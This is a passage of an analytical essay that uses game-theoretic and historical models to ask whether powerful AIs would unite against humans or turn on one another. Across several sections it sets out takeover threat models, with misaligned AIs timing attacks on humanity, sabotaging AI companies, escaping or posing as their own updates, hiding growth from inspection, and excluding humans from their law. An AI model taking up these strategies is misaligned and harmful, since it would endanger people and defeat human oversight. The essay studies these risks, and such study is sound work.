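A little randomness may be enough to get them started. Macy and Evtushenko simulated groups of 100 whose thresholds varied around an average of 25. When members followed their thresholds exactly, only about a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation. When members sometimes acted against their thresholds, about 3 percent of the time on average, participation reached 100 percent within 25 steps. Groups of 1,000 needed only ten steps, while groups of ten remained unpredictable. Copies of a language model can give different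 answers to the same question, so a large population of them might occasionally produce an early dissenter by chance. But the simulated members could join by mistake and drop out unharmed. In a two-rule society, the others would kill anyone who made that mistake, perhaps before another member made it too.

Copies may also be able to act together without waiting for anyone to go first. Bueno de Mesquita (2017) describes a citizen who dislikes the government and therefore suspects that many others do too, but can't be sure. A copy can be much surer, because the others have the same goals and reason in the same way. If ten copies have the same information and face the same choice, they will probably all decide the same way. A copy that reasoned like this would expect either all ten to dissent or none, so it wouldn't worry about being the only one. Philosophers disagree about whether such reasoning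 is sound, since one copy's choice doesn't cause the others' choices. It also becomes less reliable as the copies gain different experience. A copy that has spent a year running a power grid may decide differently from one that has spent the year negotiating contracts.

The ruler can also use the similarity between copies. It could safely put one copy in a simulated revolt and learn roughly what all of them would do. Because copies tend to act alike, a population of them is more likely to revolt all at once or not at all, and the advantage goes to whichever side uses this similarity better. A mixed population, with many models from many developers, would be more like Granovetter's crowd. Researchers have begun to measure how readily AI agents conform to a majority, which affects how high their thresholds are likely to be.

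AIs can also exchange messages much faster than people. The protests that brought down the Shah took more than a year to grow, long enough for a government to respond. Among AIs, the tenth objection could follow the first within a second. But a ruling AI would also be fast, and might cut the network at the first objection.

Fast messages are also weak evidence that others would join a revolt. Barberà and Jackson (2019) argue that mass protests reveal more about people's willingness to take part than easy communication such as social media does. A thousand messages of support could come from one AI, or from the ruler looking for dissenters. An AI that openly stopped doing its assigned work would give the others better evidence, because it would be taking a risk. Fast communication helps dissenters much more once a protest is under way than it does in starting one.

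The ruler's ability to inspect private disagreement may matter most. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to Alexander's essay, describes how the two-rule society could collapse, starting with someone who tells their family over dinner that the system is nonsense. The relatives are supposed to kill the speaker, but they agree with the speaker, and nobody expects a family to kill one of its own. In the terms used above, k is no longer small when the victim is a relative. The disagreement becomes common knowledge within the family, then spreads from group to group through private conversations with friends until nobody enforces the rules.

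Nintil concludes that only religious sects or particularly oppressive states could come close to Alexander's society in real life. That seems right for humans, who have always been able to find somewhere to talk. A ruling AI that read every message between its subordinates would learn of the first dissenting conversation. If it could also read their internal states, which MIRI doubts is possible for very capable systems, it could detect dissent before they talked.

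Inspection also removes the ignorance that makes Kuran's governments so fragile. The Shah couldn't see how many of his subjects had turned against him, but a ruler that could see this might make concessions in time, or find the one AI whose removal would stop a protest from spreading. It would have to keep its findings secret, because if the subordinates learned that 90 percent of them objected, the effect would be the same as that of the office poll. One-way inspection strongly favours the ruler. But if subordinates could inspect each other as well as the ruler can inspect them, they could find out who would join a protest before anyone had to risk starting it, and this could help dissenters more than anything else discussed here.

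### Other rules would be just as stable

This makes it possible for AIs to help eliminate a dissenter they agree with, but it doesn't make it likely, because the same reasoning also supports very different rules. Suppose every AI must protect any AI that dissents, and must cut off any AI that attacks a dissenter or refuses to help protect one. Let d be what an AI loses by protecting a dissenter, and keep k and K as they were. If d and k are both below K, no AI gains by being the only one to break this rule, so a rule that protects dissenters can be just as stable as one that eliminates them.

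Boyd and Richerson's result also can't be used to predict which rule a society will have, because the mechanism they describe can sustain almost anything. Anyone who predicts a ban on dissent therefore needs a further reason to expect that rule over the others. Alexander avoided the problem by supposing that tradition had already established his two rules.

A ruling AI would have some advantage in establishing a ban on dissent, because it could announce the ban to all its subordinates at once, and each would know that the others had heard it. But for the ban to hold, they would also have to believe that the others would enforce it. If developers had trained many of the subordinates to protect humans, and the subordinates knew this about each other, each would have some reason to expect the others to refuse.

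## Would a ruling group of AIs stop at the first dissenters?

If the ruler is a group of AIs, its members have a reason for caution that a lone ruler lacks, because an alliance that removes a dissenter could later remove one of its own members. Members who foresee this may protect a dissenter they disagree with, or they may start planning to remove another member before they have removed the dissenter.

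The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled this problem in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008). Each member of a group has a fixed amount of power, which for humans might be soldiers and for AIs might be the computers and weapons they control. Any subgroup with more than half of the total power can remove everyone else permanently and without losses. Nobody can make a binding promise, so some of the winners can then remove the others in the same way. Members want above all to survive. Survivors divide the spoils in proportion to their power, so each wants the surviving group's total power to be as small as possible.

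A group is safe in this model if it is a self-enforcing coalition, meaning that no subgroup could remove the rest and then be safe itself. The definition is recursive and starts with a single AI, which is safe because there is no other AI to remove it. Two AIs with powers of 4 and 5 are not safe, because the stronger one has more than half of the total power and will remove the weaker. Two AIs with equal power are safe, because neither has more than half.

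Suppose there are three AIs, each with a power of 1. Any two of them hold two thirds of the total and would be equally powerful after removing the third. So two of them remove the third, although the model can't predict which two.

With powers of 3, 4 and 5, any two AIs again have more than half of the total. But this time every possible pair is unequal. If the 3 and the 4 removed the 5, the 4 would then remove the 3. The 3 can work this out in advance, so it refuses to join in, and the weaker member of every other pair refuses for the same reason. All three survive, even if they can't stand each other. (The previous case depended on an exact tie. Three AIs with powers of 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 would also leave each other alone.)

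If a fourth AI with a power of 10 is added, the other three remove it. It is twice as strong as any of them, but together they have 12 of the 22 units of power, and they would be safe from one another afterwards. The strong AI can't save itself by allying with one or two of the others, because it would have more than half of the power in any such alliance and could remove its new partners right after the fight.

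| Powers of the AIs | Who survives |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | Any two |
| 3, 4, 5 | All three |
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | The 3, the 4 and the 5 |
| 3, 4, 5, 13 | The 13 alone |
| 3, 4, 5, 2 | The 3, the 4 and the 2 |

The last two rows change only the power of the fourth AI. At 13, it has more than half of the total and needs no allies. At 2, it is a useful partner for the 3 and the 4. Together the three have 9 of the 14 units, and none of them could dominate the other two. The three remove the 5 and keep more of the spoils than they would with the 5 included. An AI with a power of 10 would therefore be safer if it could give most of it away.

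The third row resembles what happened in Moscow in 1953. When Stalin died that March, Lavrentiy Beria controlled the security services and was probably the most dangerous man in the leadership. His colleagues arrested him in June and had him shot in December.

In this model, an AI's safety depends on the balance of power and not on its opinions. None of the AIs that lose out in the table has disagreed with anybody. This can protect a dissenter. Suppose that in the group with powers 3, 4 and 5, the AI with power 4 objects to how the group treats humans, and the other two disagree with it. If they remove it, the weakest AI will be left alone with the strongest, so the weakest has a good reason to protect the dissenter even though it rejects the dissenter's views. But if the dissenter is the AI with power 10 in the group of four, the others can remove it safely and would have wanted to even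 if it had agreed with them. A dissenter outside the ruling group gets no such protection unless its power would matter in a fight among the rulers.

The model also implies that a purge stops. Members join one only if they expect to be safe afterwards, so the survivors always form a self-enforcing coalition. A purge continues until one ruler is left only if one member has more than half of the power or the members don't look ahead. If the member with power 3 thought only about the next step, it would help the member with power 4 remove the member with power 5, and the member with power 4 would then rule alone.

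Even a ruling group that eventually stops may remove many members first. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin show that if members have nearly equal power, only groups of 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on are self-enforcing, with each size being twice the last plus one. A group of seven is safe because three members are too few to remove the other four, while any four, five or six who removed the rest would not be safe from each other. By this rule, a ruling group of 100 AIs would shrink to 63 in a single purge. A group of 64 would lose just one member, but a group of 62 would lose 31. So if a single AI broke down in a stable group of 63, the group could lose half of its remaining members, even though none of them had provoked a purge.

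No real government follows this arithmetic so exactly, and a group of AIs probably wouldn't either. But the arithmetic is a reason to doubt that a ruling group that has tolerated all its members for years will keep tolerating the rest after it loses one.

### When power can grow or copy itself

The model's assumptions fit some AIs worse than they fit human politicians. Power is fixed in the model, while an AI might become much more capable in a month. Suppose the stable group of AIs with 3, 4 and 5 units of power learns that the 5 will soon grow to 8. It will then have more than half of the total of 15, and it will remove the other two. The 3 and the 4 could remove it first, since they have 7 of the present 12 units. But the 4 would then have more than half of the remaining power and would remove the 3, so the 3 gains nothing by helping. Both would be better off if the 4 could promise to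 spare the 3 and be believed. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit all sides fails because one side can't be trusted to keep it later. The 3 and the 4 may therefore let the 5 grow to 8.

Growth has a different effect in the group of 3, 4, 5 and 10, where the three weaker AIs can safely remove the 10 only until its power passes 12, their combined power. The 10 would want to hide its growth, and the others would want to inspect its computers often. They may also strike on weak evidence, because waiting too long is fatal, and striking too early only removes a partner they were going to remove anyway.

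Copying makes it difficult to tell how many members a group has. In a group of 15 AIs with nearly equal power, which is one of the stable sizes, eight might be copies of one model that share its goals. Those eight may act as a single faction with more than half of the power. They have little reason to fear each other, so they can remove the other seven. The assumption that removal is permanent can also fail, because a removed AI may have a hidden copy that could return as an enemy. That risk makes a purge less attractive.

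Binding promises would change the results most. The three AIs are safe from each other only because no two of them can trust one another. If the 3 and the 4 could make an agreement that neither could break, they could remove the 5 and live safely together. Many people expect AIs to be able to make such agreements. If they can, a ruling group could be more dangerous for members left out of an agreement.

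Losses from fighting have a similar effect. In the model, the side with more power always wins and suffers no losses. If a fight between the 4 and the 5 would wreck both of them, they might leave each other alone, and then nothing would stop them from removing the 3 together.

### How dictators fall

Human dictatorships provide a rough check on how dangerous a ruler's colleagues are. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the political scientist Milan Svolik counted how dictators lost power between 1946 and 2008. About two thirds of them, 303 in all, lost it by unconstitutional means. Regime insiders overthrew 205 of those 303, or 68 percent, while popular uprisings brought down only about one in ten. Insiders therefore removed a little under half of all the dictators he studied.

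Bove and Rivera, in *Elite Co-optation, Repression, and Coups in Autocracies*, draw the same lesson from the frequency of coups and criticize theorists for concentrating on how rulers prevent mass uprisings. The last section's account of cascading open dissent is also a theory of mass uprisings. If AI rulers resemble human ones, a few AIs that share power with them and have never been silenced would threaten them more often than an uprising would.

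These figures count leaders whom insiders removed and exclude members whom a leader purged. They also give little information about whether the regime survived, as Soviet one-party rule did after Khrushchev's fall. A coup among ruling AIs could likewise replace the leader without making life better for dissenting AIs or humans.

Svolik's own explanation starts with the deal between a dictator and the allies who put him in power. The dictator wants to take more than his share, and the allies' main way to stop him is to threaten a coup. But much of what he does is secret, so they can't be sure whether he is cheating them or just governing. If they do nothing for long enough, he becomes too strong for any coup to succeed. Svolik thinks this helps explain why some dictators, like Saddam Hussein, end up with personal control while others go on sharing power. Formal institutions such as party committees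 can keep the peace by regularly showing the allies what the dictator is doing.

AIs might find this easier than humans do if each can check how much computing power the others are using. A visible and limited change in one member's share needn't start a fight, because the others can object before it becomes dangerous. But a leader who controls the measuring equipment can falsify the readings. The leader may also gain power by improving its own software, which a hardware inspection would miss.

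A ruler can also benefit from restraints. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson, 2008) considers a leader who promises rewards to those who help him win power, but is tempted to break his promises once he has won. Potential supporters know this, so a leader whom nobody can hold to account attracts only limited support. He does better by organising his supporters into a court that could bring him down if he cheated any one of them. The court works because all the supporters learn of a broken promise together, and each can expect the others to turn against the leader.

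A ruling AI that needs other AIs might do the same, for instance by keeping a record of its dealings that they can all read and it can't alter. Members of such a court would have some protection if they dissented, but only as long as the ruler needed supporters. An AI that could replace every supporter with a copy of itself would have no reason to set up a court, and one that already had a court might look for a way to dissolve it.

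### A ruler and two groups

In Myerson's model, a leader's supporters protect each other because a leader who cheats one of them might cheat the rest. Weingast applies similar reasoning to a whole population in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997). He treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens, and argues that limits on a government last only if respecting them is in officials' own interest.

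In Weingast's game, a ruler can try to wrong either of two groups, A and B. The attempt fails if both resist. If only one resists, the ruler succeeds, and that group ends up worse off than if it had not resisted. The ruler can also take from A and share the proceeds with B.

Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, ran a laboratory version with three players. When the leader wrongs one player, A, that player loses 6 points. The leader keeps 2 of them, the favoured player, B, gets 1, and the other 3 are wasted. Suppose each player who resists loses 1 point. If the game is played only once, B gains 1 point by doing nothing and loses 1 by helping A to resist successfully, so a selfish B does nothing. A doesn't resist either, because resisting alone would only lose it another point.

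If the ruler, A and B meet repeatedly, there are two main outcomes. In the bad one, neither A nor B ever expects help from the other, so the ruler takes from A in every round and bribes B. In the good one, each group helps the other as long as the other has always done the same, and the ruler leaves both alone because any attempt to take from them would fail.

The good outcome requires the groups to care enough about the future. Let p be the chance that each round is followed by another. B ends this round 2 points better off if it refuses to help A than if it resists. But A will then never help B again, so the ruler can take 6 points from B in every later round. The expected number of later rounds is p/(1 − p), so B should help if 6p/(1 − p) is greater than 2, which is true whenever p is above one quarter. Even fairly short-sighted groups could therefore protect each other, provided each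 believes the other will.

That belief is hard to establish because the groups may disagree about what counts as a wrong, and B may have a good excuse for doing nothing. Weingast applies the game to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688 and to pacts between elites, which can set a line that both sides agree the ruler must not cross. *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* draws on this research and says that a self-enforcing constitution must set clear public limits on the ruler and rest on an exchange that benefits both the ruler and the citizens who agree to it.

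Cason and Mui add a difficulty that Weingast did not consider. The ruler also remembers, and can punish a favoured group that helps the victim by making it the next victim. Leaders in their experiment did this. Repeated play made divide-and-rule less common than in a single round, but leaders still chose it at least half the time.

Two changes helped the other players. In one version, Cason and Mui reshuffled the labels A and B after each round, so the leader couldn't tell which player had resisted. Favoured players then resisted significantly more often. In another version, the two players could privately signal whether they intended to resist, which substantially reduced the number of attempts to divide them. The favoured player's signal mattered most. Some people dislike seeing a leader rob someone else and will pay to stop it, and the signal helped the victim tell whether the favoured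 player was one of them.

For AIs, both remedies depend on what the ruler can see. A ruling AI that logs every refusal can single out the AI that refused, and one that reads private messages would learn of the signals before anyone had resisted. But a few AIs that sincerely object to the mistreatment of others could have a large effect if the potential victims could identify them, because in this game one sincere ally at the right moment is enough.

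### Law among AIs

The economist Robin Hanson reached a hopeful conclusion by similar reasoning in a 2009 blog post, *Prefer Law To Values*. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, a forum post that disagrees with Hanson, quotes the main passage. Hanson compares living among much more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they most need their neighbours to respect the law and their savings. If the robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law that protects humans, humans could live comfortably on what they own. Hanson therefore wanted people to work on preserving legal institutions and worry less about giving AIs the right values.

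In Weingast's terms, property law would be the line nobody may cross. Even an AI that didn't like humans would defend a human's savings, because it would want others to defend its own.

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett makes a related case for giving AIs legal freedoms while they are still too weak to seize power. An AI whose owners can switch it off or retrain it has good reason to hide what it wants or try to escape. If it could own property and make contracts, it could pursue its goals openly. Barnett's example is an AI of roughly human ability that wants as many paperclips as possible. It could steal them and risk being shut down, but if it had legal rights, it could earn money and buy them instead.

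In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein work out which rights would be needed. They think that if no law governs relations between humans and AIs, the two sides face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by attacking, no matter what the other does. A simple promise not to switch AIs off wouldn't solve this, because humans could break it and AIs would know that. They favor giving AIs the rights to hold property, make contracts and sue for harm. The two sides could then trade, and each would lose the benefits of that trade by attacking the other.

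How much AIs would lose by attacking humans depends on how much they gain from trading with them. Suppose an AI could gain 50 from a successful attack and gets 10 a year from trade. It does better by keeping the peace if it expects the trade to last more than five years. If humans become less useful and the trade falls to 1 a year, the trade has to last more than fifty years for peace to be the better choice. This calculation leaves out the chance that an attack fails, which would also shrink as AIs grew stronger.

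One reply to Barnett is that rights don't remove the motive to cheat. An AI that owns property can get more paperclips than one that doesn't, but it might get still more by also secretly releasing a pandemic, since AIs don't fall ill. People seldom consider such plans because most of us badly want to fit in with others, and AIs might not share that desire. Barnett answers that antisocial plans are rare mainly because they tend to fail. If cheating worked reliably, people would copy the cheats and the norm against it would collapse.

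Barnett's answer is strongest for an AI that lives among many others of similar ability, any of which might catch it. An AI that could defeat everyone who might punish it has far less to fear from being caught. So Barnett's argument supports a legal order among AIs better than it supports one between powerful AIs and weak humans.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, is more pessimistic about how individual AIs would treat the law. He expects companies to give AIs different limits. He thinks an AI told to avoid getting caught breaking the law will generally do better than one told never to break it, because it has more options. It might break the law only rarely, when the gain is large and detection is unlikely. If he is right, competition would gradually fill the world with such AIs.

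One remedy Hendrycks discusses is an AI "Leviathan", a collective of AIs that restrains its selfish members. The name comes from the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who used it for a sovereign strong enough to stop people from preying on each other. The third row of the table is a small example, in which the 3, the 4 and the 5 act together against an AI that could overpower any one of them. The table also shows that a Leviathan must have more than half of the total power, and that its members must be safe from each other once they have dealt with the threat.

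A group of AIs could enforce rules on its members without first forming a government. In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) object to the common view that law requires a stable government that enforces its own rules. They argue that ordinary members of a society can do much of the enforcing, as long as a shared public institution defines what counts as a violation. For example, AIs could consult a common register of offences and refuse to trade with any AI listed in it.

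But a Leviathan that can restrain selfish AIs can also restrain dissenting ones. It would have to decide which behaviour counts as selfish, and an AI that shut down a power plant to protect a human town might look selfish to the AIs that needed the electricity. A collective that kept perfect order among its members could still treat humans however it liked if its rules didn't cover them.

### Rights for AIs only

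The main objection to relying on law is that AIs could respect each other's property, protect each other from their ruler, and still agree that none of this applies to humans. In an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that Hanson takes too much for granted. Laws protect people today partly because lawbreakers face someone stronger. Carlsmith doubts that laws against killing or disempowering humans would keep their force if AIs had most of the hard power.

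*Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* goes further and questions whether AIs would need law even among themselves. If two AIs could merge by handing their resources to one successor built to pursue a compromise between their goals, they would have no disputes for a court to settle. A legal system that AIs no longer used could hardly protect humans. This objection depends on how plausible merging is, since AIs that couldn't merge would still need some way to settle disputes.

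Mutual protection has excluded people in the past. *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, a later paper by Weingast and Sonia Mittal, concludes that American constitutional democracy was self-enforcing by about 1800, except on the issue of slavery. White men could rely on each other to defend their rights while millions of other people were enslaved. Self-enforcing democracy returned after the Civil War, again for white men.

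Legal protections for one group have sometimes spread to others. Douglass North, John Wallis and Barry Weingast suggest that equality before the law grew out of rules that at first applied only to elites. But the excluded groups in those societies could work, fight, pay taxes or strike, so the elites had reason to want their cooperation. Humans might have much less to offer a society of advanced AIs.

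The coalition model gives an idea of how much power humans would need. Suppose they act together with a power of 2, alongside the AIs with powers of 3, 4 and 5. The last row of the table shows this case, in which the AI with a power of 5 is removed and humans survive. Humans are the weakest party, but the AIs with powers of 3 and 4 want them in the group, because without them the stronger AI could remove the weaker one. Together, humans and the weaker AI outweigh the stronger one.

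If humans had a power of 0.5, they could no longer play this part. The AI with a power of 4 would outweigh the one with 3 and the humans combined, so the smaller alliance wouldn't be safe. The only safe group with enough power would be the three AIs, and they would remove the humans. The same thing happens if humans keep their power of 2 while each AI becomes ten times stronger. Humans could therefore be well protected for some years and then lose that protection without becoming any weaker, because the AIs had outgrown them.

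Critics of the exclusion argument reply that if AIs agree to take the property of the weakest members of society, the weakest AIs should worry that they will be next, just as the 3 worries about being alone with the 4. They might defend humans in order to defend themselves. Whether they would depends on which rule the AIs adopt. Many AIs would fear a rule that took rights from anyone below a certain level of ability, because the level could rise. But a rule that applied only to humans would be clear and public, and would threaten no AI. Clear public limits help groups defend their rights in Weingast's game, and here they would help AIs exclude humans safely.

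Shared ownership would make that line harder to draw. People hold much of their wealth in company shares, pension funds and loans. If AIs ran those companies and also held shares in them, cancelling the human claims could mean rewriting the records that the AIs' own claims depended on. An AI that had lent money to a human-owned firm would lose too. This supports Hanson's view that early choices about law matter, since human and AI property would be hardest to separate if both had developed under the same rules. That difficulty wouldn't stop AIs that thought separating them was worth a few years of confusion.

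Excluding a group can also cause conflict among those who benefit from the exclusion. In Mittal and Weingast's account, repeated crises over slavery threatened the United States, even though its democracy was otherwise self-enforcing, because the included group couldn't agree about the people it had left out. AIs with a stable legal order might divide over humans in the same way if some of them cared about human welfare, and each side might then look for allies among the humans. If none of them cared, they wouldn't have this disagreement, and the exclusion of humans could be as stable as the rest of their law.

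## Would misaligned AIs unite or turn on each other?

The coalition model assumes that AIs can act together when it suits them. Perri 6, the critic of takeover predictions, doubted that purely rational machines could. According to the summary in *The possibility of robot domination*, this was because purely rational agents find it harder to cooperate than people who share a culture. If machines acquired such a culture by joining human society, any power they then gained would look much like power that people gain by means we usually call legitimate.

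Whitby (2000) countered that experiments with programs playing the prisoner's dilemma suggested that some kinds of moral behaviour are entirely rational, so a programmer could build them into a machine. He claimed only that this was a strong possibility.

Language models have since weakened Perri 6's argument in a different way. They learn from human writing, so they start with much of the shared culture that Perri 6 thought robots would lack. That might help them cooperate with each other, but it might also lead some of them to side with humans. The later dispute is mostly about whom AIs would cooperate with.

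### Why rivals might unite

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky published a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. In point 34, he imagines 20 superintelligences with different goals living alongside humanity. He thinks they would cooperate with each other and leave humans out, because their agreements would depend on reasoning about each other's code, which humans can't do reliably. In point 35, he adds that playing AIs off against each other stops working once they can reason about each other's code.

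*Gaming the Future*, a book from the Foresight Institute, is much more hopeful and predicts that a variety of AIs will reproduce the checks and balances of the US constitution. A reply to the book, *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), describes how such checks could exist without helping humans. AIs might restrain each other and deal with each other by voluntary agreement, but still act towards humans like a single, unrestrained government.

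The forum writer Ruthenis finds Yudkowsky's reasons plausible but thinks a simpler one is enough. In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, he argues that powerful parties can negotiate with each other much faster than with weak ones. His example is a tribe whose land attracts two industrial nations that hate each other. The tribe makes a reasonable offer to lead one nation's rivals into a trap in return for protection.

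But suppose the tribe meets that nation's envoys once a month, while the two nations' envoys meet every week. Before the tribe's next meeting, the first nation hints to the second that the tribe dislikes it, to win a point in some other argument. The second nation becomes suspicious and harder to trap, so the tribe's offer is worth less. The second nation can also make a counter-offer, and has more to offer than the tribe. The two nations agree to exploit the tribe together, though they still don't like each other.

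This argument explains how the strong could reach terms before the weak could object, but not why the strong would keep to them. It also assumes that no AI negotiates on the humans' behalf. An AI that sincerely represented them could attend every meeting and answer every counter-offer, so the argument is weakest if humans have at least one capable AI ally.

### Colonists and horses

Robin Hanson hoped that AIs would keep the peace among themselves with laws that also protected humans. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, thinks colonial history counts against this. European powers fought each other constantly, yet they divided up much of Africa, Asia and South America more or less peacefully. A Native American who expected to benefit from whatever laws kept the peace between European nations would have been badly mistaken.

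Kokotajlo also considers a case in which all the AIs but one ally with humanity and defeat the last one. The winners may then turn on another member of the alliance. AIs would be gaining power quickly while humans were not, so the AIs would eventually benefit too little from human help to justify keeping humans in the alliance. An AI that needed human support in the meantime might find it easier to make false promises than to offer a real bargain.

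Hanson replied that he could believe AIs would become powerful, but not that they would naturally form a coalition against humans. Kokotajlo had mentioned that humans ganged up on horses. Hanson pointed out that horses didn't build humans, and that humans didn't start out in a horse society, each working for a particular horse.

Kokotajlo answered with the invented country of Atlantis, an island at the technological level of ancient Greece, with cliffs that no army can climb. European traders arrive in 1500 and can land only with permission. Atlanteans may use European tools, but their religion forbids them to learn European languages or understand European ideas. They hire European servants, then craftsmen, then managers. By 1800 Europeans outnumber them 100 to 1 and run almost the whole economy. Every European came at the invitation of an Atlantean and started as a subordinate, but Kokotajlo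 expects the Atlanteans would lose their rights or their lives long before 1800.

The story makes it hard to believe that newcomers who start in low positions will stay there. It is less helpful on whether they would unite, because the Atlanteans could lose control without any European conspiracy, as each employer in turn came to depend on people he couldn't understand. So even if Hanson is right to doubt that a coalition would form, humans could still lose power.

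The colonial record is also disputed. A commenter on Ruthenis's post objected that colonizers raced and fought each other and cooperated very little, while native peoples picked sides. The Cherokee fared much better than the Susquehannock or the Pequot, and the commenter thought their choice of allies probably mattered. But the commenter conceded that colonized peoples didn't generally end up better off. Rivalry among colonizers seems to have helped some native peoples get better terms, though often only for a while.

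### Similar goals and shared goals

AIs might not need to negotiate if they are similar enough. In *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argues that the alignment of the first advanced AI would be critical, because later ones would probably be much like it. Developers may run many copies of one model or adjust it slightly for new uses, and he expects such adjustments to leave most misaligned goals in place. A deceptive model that helps build its successor could also pass on its goals. Hubinger thinks these deceptive systems could coordinate fairly easily and all defect at once, so humans would get no warning from an earlier, clumsy attempt.

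One objection in the discussion of the post is that similarity between AIs doesn't suddenly increase what they can do as a group. If groups of AIs get better at deception gradually, as single AIs might, humans should see some failed attempts first. Another objection is that when training goes wrong, the resulting goals may be close to random, so two misaligned models would have different goals. Hubinger, however, expects training to favour the same simple substitutes for the intended goal each time, so the results might look random to humans but differ little between training runs.

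Researchers have measured the similarity of current models' errors, though not of their goals. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even if different companies had built them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models on 568 yes-or-no questions that had since been settled. The models' errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 means they moved exactly together. Shared training data is one likely cause.

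These results suggest that AIs from rival companies may misjudge the world in the same way. They don't show whether the AIs would be on the same side, because two agents can think alike and still be enemies. For example, both sides in the Second World War built similar fighter planes and battleships.

Two AIs with identical goals may still be rivals. Suppose that two copies of a model both want as many paperclips as possible to exist. Either copy would be happy for the other to run the world, since the paperclips would get made anyway. But if each copy wants to be the one in charge, only one of them can succeed, even though their goals are worded identically. Hubinger's argument supports unity only if training produces AIs that would be content to see each other win.

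### A battle royale

The best-developed case that misaligned AIs would turn on each other comes from titotal, a pseudonymous blogger who published a simple model in 2022. Titotal assumes for the sake of argument that most advanced AIs will pursue a fixed goal at all costs. An AI that wants paperclips and an AI that wants pencils would then threaten each other as much as either threatens humans, and each would eventually have to destroy the other.

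A misaligned AI that wants to take over has to decide when to attack. If it waits, it can grow stronger and has a better chance, P, of defeating humanity. But the number of competing AIs, N, also grows. If all of them are equally likely to win the final war among AIs, its chance of ending up in control is P divided by N.

Much depends on whether P or N grows faster, as these invented numbers illustrate. In the second column, P starts at 1 percent and doubles every year until it reaches 100 percent, while N starts at 1 and grows by half every year. In the third column, P grows by half every year and N doubles.

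| Year of attack | Chance if P grows faster | Chance if N grows faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 3.2% | 0.3% |
| 6 | 5.6% | 0.2% |
| 7 | 5.9% | 0.1% |
| 8 | 3.9% | 0.1% |

An AI that improves quickly would do better to attack in year 4, with a riskier plan that gave it an even chance against humanity, than to wait until year 7, when it would be certain to beat humanity but would face more rivals. In year 4 it would be one of only about five AIs, so its overall chance of winning would be about 10 percent. If it did wait for certainty, it should attack in year 7, before even more rivals appear.

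In what Titotal calls the kamikaze scenario, an AI that improves slowly should attack at once, even though it will almost certainly lose. If most early AIs were like this, humans would see many failed attacks and have time to respond. Titotal thinks that taking over the world is very hard and that early AIs will be fairly stupid, so the number of rivals will probably grow faster than any one AI's chance of success.

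An AI could also try to slow the arrival of rivals. It might sabotage AI companies, or trick a competitor into an attack that killed hundreds or thousands of people, so that frightened governments would restrict new AI. In one of titotal's examples, an AI that managed this by year 3 raised its overall chance of success from 1 percent to 2 percent. If the same plan took six years, too many rivals would already exist, and the AI would have done better to attack at the start.

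Some of a misaligned AI's rivals would be its own replacements. Developers update software constantly, and an update may change what an AI wants. If the old version wants blue paperclips and the new one wants red, the old version gets nothing when the new one wins. The new version has fewer bugs and more data, so the old one must act early, by escaping, sabotaging the update or posing as the new version. The earliest test versions have the least time, since their developers are sure to replace them.

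All this depends on how many AIs there are. If building one took a vast facility that few could afford, the number of AIs (N) would hardly grow, and an AI would lose little by waiting. Titotal also accepts that the model is irrelevant if the first advanced AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful within months.

### Why not wait together?

Two AIs would both do better if they left each other alone until they had dealt with humanity. Titotal uses made-up payoffs to explain why they might attack each other anyway. If both wait, each gets 50. If one attacks first, it gets 51 and the other gets 10. If both attack, each gets 20.

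| One AI's payoff | The other waits | The other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| It attacks | 51 | 20 |
| It waits | 50 | 10 |

Attacking is better in both columns, so both AIs attack and end up with 20 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma. People often escape one with the help of a third party who punishes cheating, but titotal notes that the only third party strong enough would be another AI, whose goal is to destroy them both.

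The result depends on the one-point difference between 51 and 50. Suppose that attacking first yields only 49, perhaps because a fight would alert humans to both AIs. Each AI should then wait if it expects the other to wait. This is a coordination problem with two equilibria, one of which is peace. That peace is fragile because an AI that waits does so badly if it is attacked. With these payoffs, an AI should wait only if it is more than about 91 percent sure that the other will.

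Unequal growth makes waiting even harder. A fast-growing AI is willing to wait, but a slower one falls further behind every month and has good reason to strike while it can. AIs can also have conflicting goals for humans. Titotal imagines an AI that wants to keep people alive and fill them with morphine to make them happy. That AI can't let the paperclip maker kill everyone, so it might join an alliance against humanity and then betray its allies. An AI that hoped to win people's trust could report the others' plots, which would please the humans and cripple a competitor.

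### Are the goals really all-or-nothing?

Misaligned AIs with conflicting goals might compromise, because an AI that wants as much as possible of something would still prefer some to none. Titotal argues that such AIs must fight to the death because only one goal can win. But a commenter on titotal's post suggested that an AI that wants red paperclips and one that wants blue could agree to make purple ones, or to fill 70 percent of the universe with red and 30 percent with blue.

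The appeal of such a compromise depends on the AI's goal. Suppose two equally strong AIs can either split the world's resources evenly or fight, and a fight destroys a fifth of the resources and leaves the winner with the rest. The table shows how good each outcome is for an AI, as a percentage of its best possible outcome.

| What the AI wants | Even split | Fight |
|---|---|---|
| To prove theorems, for which a tenth of the resources is enough | 100 | 50 |
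| As many paperclips as possible | 50 | 40 |
| A world that contains nothing but paperclips | 0 | 50 |

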